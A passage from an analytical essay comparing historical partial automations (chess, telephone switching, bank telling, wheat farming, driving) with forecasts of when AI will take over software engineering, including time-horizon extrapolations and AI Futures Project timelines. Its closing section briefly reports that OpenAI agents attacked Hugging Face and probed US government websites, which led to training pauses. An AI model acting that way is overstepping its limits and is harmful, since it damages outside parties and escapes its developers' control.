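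The cases can't provide these observations, because people chose which projects to attempt and which to write about. A company is more likely to publish a successful port than one it abandoned after a week. The Bun port shows that one engineer can supervise a project of this size when the tests are thorough, but it doesn't show how many projects have such tests. The two rejected papers show only that particular agents failed at particular questions. Anthropic's staff get access to new models earlier than almost anyone else, so their experience may not be typical.

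A fairer sample, chosen before anyone knew how the projects would turn out, would include every project that several ordinary software firms started in a given month. If the firms recorded the human hours spent on each of the five kinds of work, and repeated this with each new generation of models, they could see which kinds were shrinking.

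## How long earlier automations stayed partial

No company has fully automated software development, but automation in other jobs is far enough along to show how long people can keep doing the remaining work. Machines now choose the moves in the strongest chess and connect every local telephone call in the United States. People still work as bank tellers, farmers and drivers, although machines took over much of that work long ago.

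| Case | When machines did most of the work | When machines did all of it | Last human part | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Around 1997 to 2005 | By about 2017, for choosing moves | Choosing and steering the programs | Professionals still play each other |
| Local telephone switching, US | 1930s | 1978 | Small exchanges | Operators fell by nearly half when a city converted |
| Bank telling, US | Routine cash work, from the 1990s | Not yet | Sales, advice and unusual requests | Rose slowly, then fell after about 2010 |
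| Wheat farming, US | Before 1890 | Not yet | Decisions, repairs and supervision | Farm work peaked around 1910, then collapsed |
| Driving | 1995, in a demonstration | 2020, in part of one city | Rare situations | No visible national effect so far |

### Chess

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played the first match of "advanced chess", in which both players could consult an engine, a program that analyses positions and suggests moves. The person was supposed to supply the strategy and the engine the calculation. Engines had only just become good enough for this. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a player writing about postal games recalls that the engines on sale in 1996 were still too weak to matter much.

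Between 2005 and 2008, "freestyle" tournaments let people team up with chess engines however they liked. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that these teams, known as centaurs, did better than the best people and the best engines alone. The human players said they had learned where their judgment was better than the engine's, even though the engine was much stronger overall.

To find out whether the person is adding anything, one has to compare the team with the engine alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, separates two quantities that people often confuse:

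**augmentation = team's performance − person's performance**

**synergy = team's performance − performance of the better of the two alone**

If a person scores 20 points alone, an engine scores 90 alone and the two score 85 together, augmentation is 65 points, the team's gain over the person alone. Synergy is −5, because the team scores 5 points less than the engine alone.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* made this comparison by using a later engine, Stockfish 4, to grade the moves in 850 freestyle performances and 849 performances by engines playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move. But the freestyle teams' average error was slightly larger than the engines'. The study graded moves rather than results, and some of the engine games allowed more thinking time, so it suggests that people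 were still adding a little in 2008.

By 2017 centaurs, teams of a person and a chess engine, had probably lost their advantage over engines alone. In a large freestyle tournament that year, an engine finished first and the best centaur third. One tournament is weak evidence, but engines had become far stronger than the people using them. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) studied 112 people who had played in centaur or engine tournaments up to 2017. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, these people averaged slightly over 1,800 and their engines 3,155. Draws made up 39% of games between unaided people, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games, and more draws made it harder for any player to stand out.

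A person that much weaker than the engine has far more chances to spoil its moves than to improve them. Suppose an engine plays 99 good moves out of 100. A partner who corrects the one bad move but also replaces two good ones with bad ones leaves the team with 98 good moves.

People kept a role in chess for a while by moving to a different task. The review cites Krakowski and colleagues' finding that skill at chess became less useful for predicting who won, while skill at choosing and tuning engines mattered more. Programs then took over part of that work too. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a program that decides which engine to follow when they disagree. Shoresh trained a network to choose between a strong engine and a program that imitates human play, and found that in principle the combination could still beat either one alone. Human-style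 judgment may therefore still be useful in chess, even if a program can supply it.

Correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, adds less proof than some people think. A commenter in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, counted 126 draws and no wins in the world championship that began in 2022. The count is unverified, and even if it is right, every player has an engine, so the games never test a team against an engine alone. Perfect play by both sides may also simply lead to a draw.

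If the period of partial automation in chess began with Deep Blue, people could improve on the engines' play for between 10 and 20 years. People still play chess professionally, but only because audiences want to watch them.

### Telephone switching

Telephone operators used to connect calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical replacement in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and converted its last manual exchange in 1978, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021). Dial service had reached 32% of AT&T's network by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but the rest took roughly another 40 years. Someone quoted in connection with Congressional hearings around 1940 had expected complete mechanisation "in a few years".

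Feigenbaum and Gross give different reasons for the late start and the late finish. AT&T started late because almost everything else it did depended on the operators, who timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped confused callers. Customers asked for an exchange by name, which nobody could dial until AT&T put letters next to the numbers on the dial. The company also had to replace telephones and directories, rewire exchanges and teach the public to dial.

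Their model shows why a firm in this position might automate nothing for a long time. Suppose automating either switching or the work connected to it saves 0.2 per unit of output, and having both manual or both automated saves another 0.3, because they fit together. From a base of 1, the running cost is:

| Switching | Connected work | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Manual | 0.7 |
| Automated | Manual | 0.8 |
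| Automated | Automated | 0.3 |

Automating switching alone makes the firm worse off, even though the machine is cheaper than the operator. Automating everything cuts the cost by more than half, which benefits the firm if the saving covers the price of the equipment.

The late finish had more to do with town size. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, so an exchange area with 45,000 subscribers has about a billion, while one with 2,000 has about 2 million. Machines therefore saved far more in large cities. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least partly converted, but only 7% of those outside the top 500 had. The last exchange to convert was on Santa Catalina Island, which had about 2,000 residents.

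Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that AT&T automated slowly because it lacked competition. The company was a regulated monopoly, and regulators let it raise prices to pay for new equipment, which gave it a reason to install more. The delay wasn't peculiar to AT&T, since automation took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. But both countries had state-owned telephone services, so their dates don't show how fast competing firms would have moved.

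Local telephone switching remained only partly automated for decades in the country as a whole. Within any one town, though, it went from fully manual to fully automatic almost at once, and a small city usually switched over in a single night.

Even then, some operators stayed. AT&T's engineers had expected to need 70–80% fewer, but in cities of up to 100,000 people the number fell by nearly 50%, because long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies still needed a person. The engineers had large cities in mind, which may account for some of the difference. The operators who remained were older on average, and the exchanges hired more clerks, mechanics and managers. *Answering the Call of Automation*, by Feigenbaum and Gross, finds that young women who entered the labour market later were as likely to find work as those before them, mostly in offices and services. Ten years on, the existing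 operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or to have no job.

### Bank tellers

People often cite bank tellers to show that automation need not destroy jobs. Cash machines (ATMs) arrived in the United States in the 1970s and spread quickly from the mid-1990s, the economist James Bessen writes in an article excerpted by Finch Capital. Econlife (2015) gives the best-known numbers. Between 1985 and 2002, cash machines increased from 60,000 to 352,000 and tellers from 500,000 to 527,000. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them.

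The teller numbers are less reassuring than they look. The number of tellers grew by 5% while total US employment grew by about a quarter, so tellers' share of jobs fell. Much of the growth in teller jobs also came before cash machines were common. The University of Michigan estimates that there were just under 300,000 tellers in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010. If these counts are comparable with Bessen's, two thirds of that increase had happened by 1985.

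Cash machines also took over less of the job than the story implies. Bessen estimated that a typical urban branch went from about 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. McKenzie argues in *The branch banking model* that banks build branches to sell accounts and that routine transactions are incidental. If so, the machines automated only a secondary part of what branches do.

The number of tellers finally fell because customers visited branches less often. The median branch handled 10,200 transactions a month in 2007 and 7,600 in 2012. Fortune (2016) reported that banks had cut tellers and built mobile apps for routine needs, though small businesses still wanted to deposit cash and negotiate loans in person. The US had fewer than 400,000 tellers by 2022.

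Bank teller employment held up for decades under partial automation, then fell by about a third in roughly 12 years, while tellers were still doing part of the job. It fell because a second technology made branch visits unnecessary. The equivalent for engineers would be customers asking an AI system to do something directly and no longer needing a separate program for it.

### Farming

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei uses farming to describe how automation usually proceeds. Better ploughs first made farmers more productive. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole parts of the work, which made the remaining parts more valuable. Even with 90% of the job automated, he argues, people can do ten times as much of the other 10%. Farm employment collapsed only when machines did nearly all the work. Gans quotes him making the same point about AI in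 May 2026.

American wheat fits this quite well. The US Department of Agriculture's historical estimates give the labour needed to grow 100 bushels:

| Year | Hours of labour | Reduction since 1830 |
|---|---|---|
| 1830 | 250–300 | |
| 1890 | 40–50 | about 84% |
| 1930 | 15–20 | about 94% |
| 1987 | 3 | about 99% |

Farmers passed 90% sometime between 1890 and 1930 and reached about 99% in the 1980s, so going from 90% to about 99% took at least 57 years. Some of the saving came from better seed and fertiliser, which raised the yield of each acre, so the table overstates what machines did.

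The number of Americans working on farms peaked around 1910, when the labour needed per bushel of wheat had probably fallen by close to 90%. This fits Amodei's account, but the country was also settling new land and feeding a fast-growing population, and wheat was easier to mechanise than most crops. Agriculture's share of employment had already been falling for a century, and it dropped from about 41% in 1900 to under 2% in 2000.

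On mechanized farms, people still decide what to plant, repair the machines and do the work the machines can't. They also pick most strawberries by hand, because ripe ones are hard to find among the leaves and easy to crush.

Amodei doesn't expect AI to follow the same path as earlier automations. He thinks it is improving too fast, covers too many kinds of work at once, and loses its weaknesses too quickly for people to settle into the work it can't yet do.

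### Driving

In 1995 a car built at Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a 2,850-mile trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego. Two researchers worked the accelerator and brake, and steered for the remaining 50 miles or so. Waymo did not offer the public rides with nobody at the wheel until 25 years later, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

The remaining 2% took so long partly because the list of problems was open-ended. Engineers can teach a car to handle roadworks, but it may then encounter a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a mattress on the motorway. Each situation is rare, but there are many of them. A car that handled all but one mile in 10,000 would still get into trouble about once a year if it drove as far as a typical American.

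Driving errors can kill people within a second or two, so a safety driver had to watch the road the whole time a car was driving itself. Because the safety driver worked as many hours as an ordinary driver, a car that drove 99% of the miles by itself saved no labour. Companies got no return from the automation until the car was good enough to drive with nobody at the wheel.

Proving that driverless cars were good enough also took time. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet causes no more than one death per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take nearly 14 years to cover that distance. Companies can learn faster by running more cars or by counting injuries, which are much more common, but regulators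 and passengers have to accept that evidence.

A serious error can also set a company back years. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business 14 months later.

In late 2026, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. They keep to areas their operators have approved, and remote staff help cars that get stuck. Each worker can look after many cars, so the companies finally save labour, but their fleets are still tiny compared with the millions of people who drive for a living.

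### What lengthened each interval

Four features might explain why some of these intervals lasted longer than others.

| | How soon people can check a result | Cost of a typical serious error | Whether the task changes | What people had to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Within hours, by playing a game | A lost game | No | Nothing |
| Telephone switching | At once | A wrong connection | Little | Exchanges, telephones, directories |
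| Bank telling | The same day | Money, often recoverable | Yes, towards sales | Machines and branch layouts |
| Wheat farming | By harvest | Part of a crop | Slowly | Tractors, harvesters, seed |
| Driving | After millions of miles | Injury or death | Roads and traffic vary all the time | Vehicles |
| **Software engineering** | **Seconds to months** | **Trivial to very severe** | **Constantly** | **Little equipment, but many procedures** |

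Equipment probably explains much of why automation stayed partial longer in telephone switching than in chess. Both tasks were easy to check, and errors did little harm. But a chess player could install a better engine in an afternoon, while AT&T had to rebuild thousands of exchanges. Software engineering is much closer to chess in this respect, since a firm can switch to a new model as soon as it comes out.

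A firm's procedures can still delay its gains from AI. AT&T's operators coordinated billing, enquiries and fault-finding, and engineers have much undocumented knowledge about who relies on what. A firm may need better tests, tighter permissions for agents and a new way of approving changes before it benefits much. By contrast, Feigenbaum and Gross note that farmers quickly adopted hybrid corn wherever it suited local conditions, because it hardly changed how they farmed. If old systems are software's equivalent of the small exchanges, that would help explain the small gain from AI in older codebases at the company that He and colleagues studied.

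Software tasks cover almost the whole range, both in how easy they are to check and in how much harm an error can do. An agent that speeds up a calculation can test its work in seconds and try again if it makes a mistake. A change to an online shop's payment system is more like driving, because a rare fault may go unnoticed for months and then expose every customer's card details. People will probably leave the first kind of work to AI early and stay involved in the second for much longer.

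Unlike someone supervising a self-driving car, an engineer can usually undo a bad change, and can check an agent's work in less time than it would take to do it. Partial automation of software work therefore saves labour from the start, which gives firms a reason to keep extending it. They can also stop partway and still be better off, which car companies could not do.

Software differs most from chess in that its tasks change. The rules of chess stayed the same while engines improved, so the engines had to catch up only once. Bank telling is a better comparison, because tellers moved from counting cash to selling. Engineers may keep moving to new tasks in the same way, but the chess players who moved from choosing moves to choosing engines kept that job for only a few years.

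In chess, it was also easy to test whether people were still needed, because anyone could enter an engine by itself. Few software firms have tried the equivalent, which would be to let an agent run a product alone and compare the result with a team's. Without that comparison, a firm could keep its engineers long after they stop improving the product, or dismiss them too early.

### How far five cases can take the argument

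Five cases are too few to separate four causes, particularly when the causes overlap. In driving, errors can do serious harm, checking is slow and equipment is expensive, so the history of driving automation doesn't show which of these mattered most. These cases are also famous, and people remember automations that were dramatic or surprisingly slow more than tasks that went from manual to automatic in a year without trouble. A fair sample would include many such tasks and would probably have a shorter average interval.

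The lengths also depend on the starting date. Automating telephone switching took 89 years from Strowger's invention, 59 from AT&T's first dial telephones, and about 40 from the point where machines handled most of the network. Automating driving took 25 years if the car on the 1995 trip counts as doing most of the driving, though it couldn't brake for itself. Counting from 2009, when Google began its project, gives 11 years. The interval hasn't ended in towns without driverless taxis.

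In software, the start of the interval in which AI does most but not all of an engineer's job also depends on what is counted. By Amodei's estimates of February 2026, it had begun at Anthropic when measured in lines of code, but not in hours.

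## Forecasts of when the remaining work will be automated

The end of the interval is as hard to define as its start, but many people have tried to predict it. Several executives have predicted when AI would take over engineers' work, and some of the dates they gave have passed.

### How earlier predictions turned out

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that Meta and other companies would "probably" have an AI that year that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer", though it would be very expensive to run at first (Fortune, 2025). By the end of the year, agents could write much of the code a mid-level engineer writes, but they couldn't do the job. Anthropic's staff had some of the best access to AI, yet more than half of those surveyed in August 2025 said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their work. Zuckerberg's forecast was wrong on an ordinary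 reading, although "effectively" and "a sort of" allow a looser reading on which he was right.

Amodei made his best-known prediction at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025. He thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that it "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't specify whose code. If he meant the whole industry, he was far too early, since AI wrote only about half of new code even at Google in early 2026. Redwood Research found that he was right about some teams at Anthropic but not about the whole company. Anthropic's own figure was still only "more than 80%" in May 2026, two months after the twelve-month mark.

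In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was AI-generated. He had submitted 49 pull requests in two days, all written by Claude, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's figure for merged code four months later was lower, so Cherny was probably rounding up or counting more kinds of code.

The rest of Amodei's March 2025 answer has proved more accurate. He said programmers would still have to specify what an app should do, make the main design decisions, fit new code in with old code and judge whether a design was secure. Engineers at Anthropic were still doing all of this more than a year later. He expected AI to take over these "little islands" eventually, but gave no date.

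He came closer to giving one at Davos in January 2026, when he said "I think… I don't know… we might be six to twelve months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end. Rahul M (2026) quotes him in *We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do*, a headline that leaves out "might", "most" and "maybe".

That window closes in January 2027. By late November 2026, the evidence was strongly against AI doing "all" of the work by then. At Anthropic, none of the rated R&D work had reached the autonomous level by August, and Claude led only 26% of it. At OpenAI, agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October. These figures also make "most" doubtful, though they cover AI research rather than engineering alone. A few weeks after Davos, Amodei gave a longer range, telling Patel that he expected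 end-to-end coding in one or two years.

Infobae's *El creador de Claude Code prevé que los empleos de ingeniero* (2026) reports a newer prediction from Cherny. In November 2026, he told CNN that software engineering jobs would start to disappear before the end of the year, but that he couldn't predict how long the change would take. Some engineers lose their jobs every year, so his claim about when the losses would start would be very hard to disprove.

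None of these predictions came with a probability. Someone who says that AI "might" do the whole job within a year can claim to have been right whatever happens. If they gave that prediction and twenty others a 30% chance each, anyone could later check whether about 30% of them came true.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

Forecasters can avoid some of this vagueness by extending a measured trend, such as the growth of METR's time horizons. Suppose that an agent could replace an engineer once its 50% horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) reached 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours would have to double about seven times to get there (32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048). In general:

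**days needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)**

METR's January 2026 figures include two doubling times, 89 days for models released since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Seven doublings would take about 620 days at the faster rate and 1,370 at the slower one. If the count starts in May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, the agent would arrive in January 2028 or February 2030.

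The starting point is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of that interval, and for a target of three work-years. The first number in each cell uses the 89-day doubling time, and the second uses the 196-day one.

| Current 50% horizon | Days to one work-year (2,000 hours) | Days to three work-years (6,000 hours) |
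|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 700 or 1,540 | 840 or 1,850 |
| 16 hours | 620 or 1,370 | 760 or 1,680 |
| 55 hours | 460 or 1,020 | 600 or 1,330 |

The forecast dates range from August 2027 to June 2031. The doubling time matters most, because changing it from 89 to 196 days makes every wait 2.2 times as long. With an 89-day doubling time, tripling the target from one year to three adds only about 140 days, so the choice of target is one of the less important assumptions.

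The required success rate matters much more. For an employer who needs an agent to succeed 80% of the time, the starting point is Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. If that horizon doubles at the same rates, it reaches 2,000 hours after about 830 or 1,830 days. For 99% reliability, the curve through METR's two values gives a starting horizon of about four minutes, and the wait grows to about 1,300 or 2,900 days, until late 2029 or the spring of 2034. These two dates are very rough because the four-minute figure is itself an extrapolation.

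AI is also further behind on some of an engineer's tasks than on others. Epoch AI cites a finding that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures but were growing at about the same rate, roughly two doublings a year. A horizon 40 times shorter is 5.3 doublings behind, and one 100 times shorter is 6.6 behind, so AI would reach any given horizon on these tasks about three years later than on the tasks METR measures. If an engineer has to test the payment page by clicking through it as a customer would, that testing could be one of the last parts of the job to be automated.

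Naam objects to forecasts that extend METR's chart, because they imply that by 2027 AI will do tasks that take people years, far beyond what data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's October results imply a horizon of a little over two hours. Starting a forecast there instead of at 16 hours would add about three doublings, or about 270 days if the horizon doubles every 89 days. Slower growth would add more time. Four months of data are too few to establish a new trend, but they make the 89-day doubling time doubtful for messy work.

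It is also unclear why 2,000 hours should be the target. An engineer's year consists of many tasks, most of them short, connected by knowledge of the system and the people who use it. An agent could have a horizon of 2,000 hours on well-specified projects and still lack this knowledge, such as why a customer depends on an odd feature. Several agents with shorter horizons might do the whole job if they handed work to one another well enough.

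### Davidson's model of the interval

In his 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He included tasks from the whole economy, weighted by their economic value.

The model measures this distance in effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson's central assumption was that automating everything would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20%. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, closing that gap would take four years. But in the model, investment also rises as AI becomes more useful, and AI takes over part of the research that improves chips and algorithms. These effects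 shorten the interval, and his median estimate was about three years.

The 10,000-fold gap was a judgment informed by comparisons such as the differences between animal brains, and nobody had measured it for any job. Davidson's interval also begins much earlier than the point at which AI does most of a job. Still, the model shows that forecasting the interval requires estimates of how much harder the last tasks are than the first and how quickly AI's abilities grow in the meantime.

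The Epoch AI researcher who tested agents on his own work, which is mostly writing and analysis, made a similar but less formal forecast. He expects AI to become able to do large parts of his current job between 2027 and 2029. He then expects to spend "a handful more years" managing several AIs, dealing with their strange weaknesses and doing more high-level thinking before AI replaces him entirely.

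### Forecasts of an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The group originally based its forecast on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say this method has "huge weaknesses", including that no particular horizon, and perhaps no finite one, corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate the speed-up that AI gives engineers at AI companies. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 to get the gain and assume that the gain doubles at regular intervals:

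**months needed = doubling time × log₂((target speed-up − 1) / (current speed-up − 1))**

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the speed-up that corresponds to an automated coder at 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that leads to May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives a sense of how firm the date is:

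| Change to Kokotajlo's numbers | Arrival of the automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current speed-up of 1.2, the top of the range the group takes from METR's second trial | May 2029 |
| Current speed-up of 4, from Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from Anthropic's surveys after a correction | November 2027 |
| Target speed-up of 32, from the group's full model | September 2028 |

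The method depends heavily on what engineers believe about their own speed. Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their speed, but argue that this needn't distort the doubling time unless the bias has grown. That is correct, but the bias could well have grown, because engineers who haven't written code by hand for a year have less and less idea how long it would take. In the surveys, the reported gain in speed rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, or 3.6 doublings. If staff had judged the gain correctly at first but reported three times the true gain by the end, the true gain would have doubled only twice.

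The Indian Express reports that by October 2026, users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Putting 12 into the formula would move the forecast for the automated coder up to about February 2027. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them.

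The full forecasts from August 2026 combine the speed-up method with time horizons, AI companies' revenue and each author's judgment. They assume that AI companies go as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
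| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasts use the same model and most of the same evidence, but their medians differ by more than two years and their late dates by 40 years. They are fairly close on how soon the remaining work could be automated, and differ mostly on how long it could take if the trend doesn't hold.

Their medians have also moved a lot. The scenario published in April 2025 had AI automate coding in 2027, though Kokotajlo later said his own estimate was longer even then. At the end of 2025 the group pushed its dates back, and he gave his as "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Within about eight months, his expected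 wait had shrunk from nearly four years to 15 months. Forecasters should update on new evidence, but revisions this large suggest that any single date deserves little weight.

### An automated coder might still leave work for engineers

The definition of the automated coder compares a company losing its engineers with it losing its AI. Suppose that a company with both produces 100 units of software. It would produce 40 without the engineers and 5 without AI. It would rather lose the engineers, so the milestone has passed. But the engineers still add 60 units, so the company has good reason to keep them.

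The automated coder milestone therefore means that AI alone is more useful than people alone. It would be close to full automation, since AI must be able to do every essential part of the job at least in some way, but people could still improve the result. Chess engines passed a similar point in 1997, and people could still improve the engines' play for another 10 to 20 years. If software followed the same pattern, the automated coder would arrive well before people stopped improving the result. The pattern may not repeat, because engines in 1997 were only slightly better than the best human player, and AI models are improving much faster than engines did.

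### The forecasts of November 2026

Several forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. The rate had increased 1.9-fold since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

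Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is harder than the automated coder because it requires good judgment about research as well as code.

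They took METR's figures to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly the result of attributing 80% of a 90% increase to AI. Because compute also limits research, Redwood Research's formula implies that employees would have to be about 3.7 times as productive to speed up all progress this much. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of this much acceleration by November.

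The group used several methods to turn this into a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research judgment, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that each extra point of AI capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's R&D at each automation level | Late 2027 |
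| Growth in the speed-up reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

These methods aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They rely mostly on data from Anthropic, and several use METR's estimate directly. The February date also comes from only the few simulations in which AI had already sped up progress enough, and everything tends to go fast in those. When the group also required the simulations to match a more modest speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later. The method based on automation levels has the further problem that the share of work at the highest level was still zero when Anthropic last reported it.

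According to Infobae, METR warned that the index behind its estimate may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period used for comparison. METR also noted that the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more of the research. A system card published shortly before had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's number was higher because it included newer, unreleased models that outsiders can't test.

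In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He thinks some people are overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what the AI companies had been saying, and that they should have changed their minds months earlier. He also points out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date a lot.

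The November forecast describes the company with the best AI, which builds its own tools and has unusually strong reasons to automate. Even if the forecast is right, it doesn't give a date for software engineering as a whole, since a hospital with twenty-year-old billing software could still employ engineers in 2028.

### Whether AI's help with research shortens the interval

AI that improves AI research could bring all these dates forward. In the simplest case, progress moves to a faster but steady pace. Work that would take four years at the old rate then takes 2.1 years at 1.9 times that rate. If the pace keeps rising, say to twice the old rate in the first year and four times in the second, the same work takes 1.5 years.

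Each improvement in AI speeds up research, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on which effect is larger. Suppose each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. If each doubling makes research 1.7 times as fast, the next one takes 1.5/1.7, or 88%, as long as the last. If each doubling makes research only 1.3 times as fast, the next one takes 1.5/1.3, or 115%, as long.

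| | Days for seven doublings, if the first takes 89 |
|---|---|
| Research gets 1.7 times as fast with each doubling | 440 |
| Research speeds up just enough to keep pace | 620 |
| Research gets 1.3 times as fast with each doubling | 1,000 |

Both cases start from the same doubling time, so data on today's pace wouldn't distinguish them. This is why forecasters can disagree so much about whether the time horizon will grow faster than exponentially. If it does, as in the first case, the choice of target matters much less, because the doubling times add up to no more than about 760 days, however many doublings there are.

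METR's finding that AI has probably sped up Anthropic's progress supports the first half of this argument, that AI helps, but doesn't establish how quickly improvements get harder to find. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and had no confidence in that conclusion. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to know by how much. He summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

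The timing may depend mainly on research judgment, which there is little evidence about. The blog post *2027*, on the personal blog therandomarchivist, describes a benchmark called TasteVal that tests AI's judgment about which experiments to run. Performance recently doubled about every three months on a measure based on how much computing power the experiments need, but every 14.6 months on a stricter measure, the quality reached on a fixed budget. At those rates, four doublings would take one year or almost five. The post also reports that Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, moved his preferred year for fully automated AI research from 2028 to 2027 in October, citing results on AI's scientific creativity and research judgment.

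Faster research would also shorten only part of the wait. It would produce better models sooner, but it wouldn't speed up approval by a bank's auditors, and customers would still need time to find out whether they like a product.

### Adoption and new work

In the February 2026 interview, Amodei said that models are improving quickly and also spreading quickly through the economy. He expects them to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. A large company has to get legal approval, change security permissions and adapt its old software before an agent can do much. Individual developers and start-ups therefore adopt a tool many months before a big food company does.

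Patel called this explanation "cope". He argued that companies hire people all the time, although a new employee may be a bad choice and takes months to learn what an AI could read in minutes. If AI could really do the job, adopting it should be easier than hiring. His argument is a good reason to suspect that AI's missing abilities cause some of the delay people blame on slow adoption. But a company that lets an agent work without supervision has to change who may approve a release, which hiring an employee doesn't usually require.

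Programmers' attitudes may also slow automation. Infobae mentions a Stack Overflow survey of 30,000 programmers in which six in ten said they actively try to avoid AI. That is hard to reconcile with the wide use of coding agents, so the result probably depends on how the question was worded. Still, employers can't assume that engineers will hand over their work as soon as a model can do it.

The date also depends on whether new kinds of work count as software engineering. Cherny expects the job title to become something like "builder", for people who work with designers and other teams and decide what to build. If those people count as software engineers, the interval could continue long after AI has taken over everything engineers did in 2025, but if they count as product managers, it would already have ended. The classification matters little to the company, but it matters a great deal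 to anyone judging whether a forecast came true.

### Deliberate pauses

AI companies can also choose to slow down, and in 2026 some did. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Axios reported. In September it paused training of its latest models after agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press. It also withdrew the planned GPT-6.1 Astra because of failures in alignment, which means getting AI to do what its developers intend, according to the October news in thezvi's *AI #188*.

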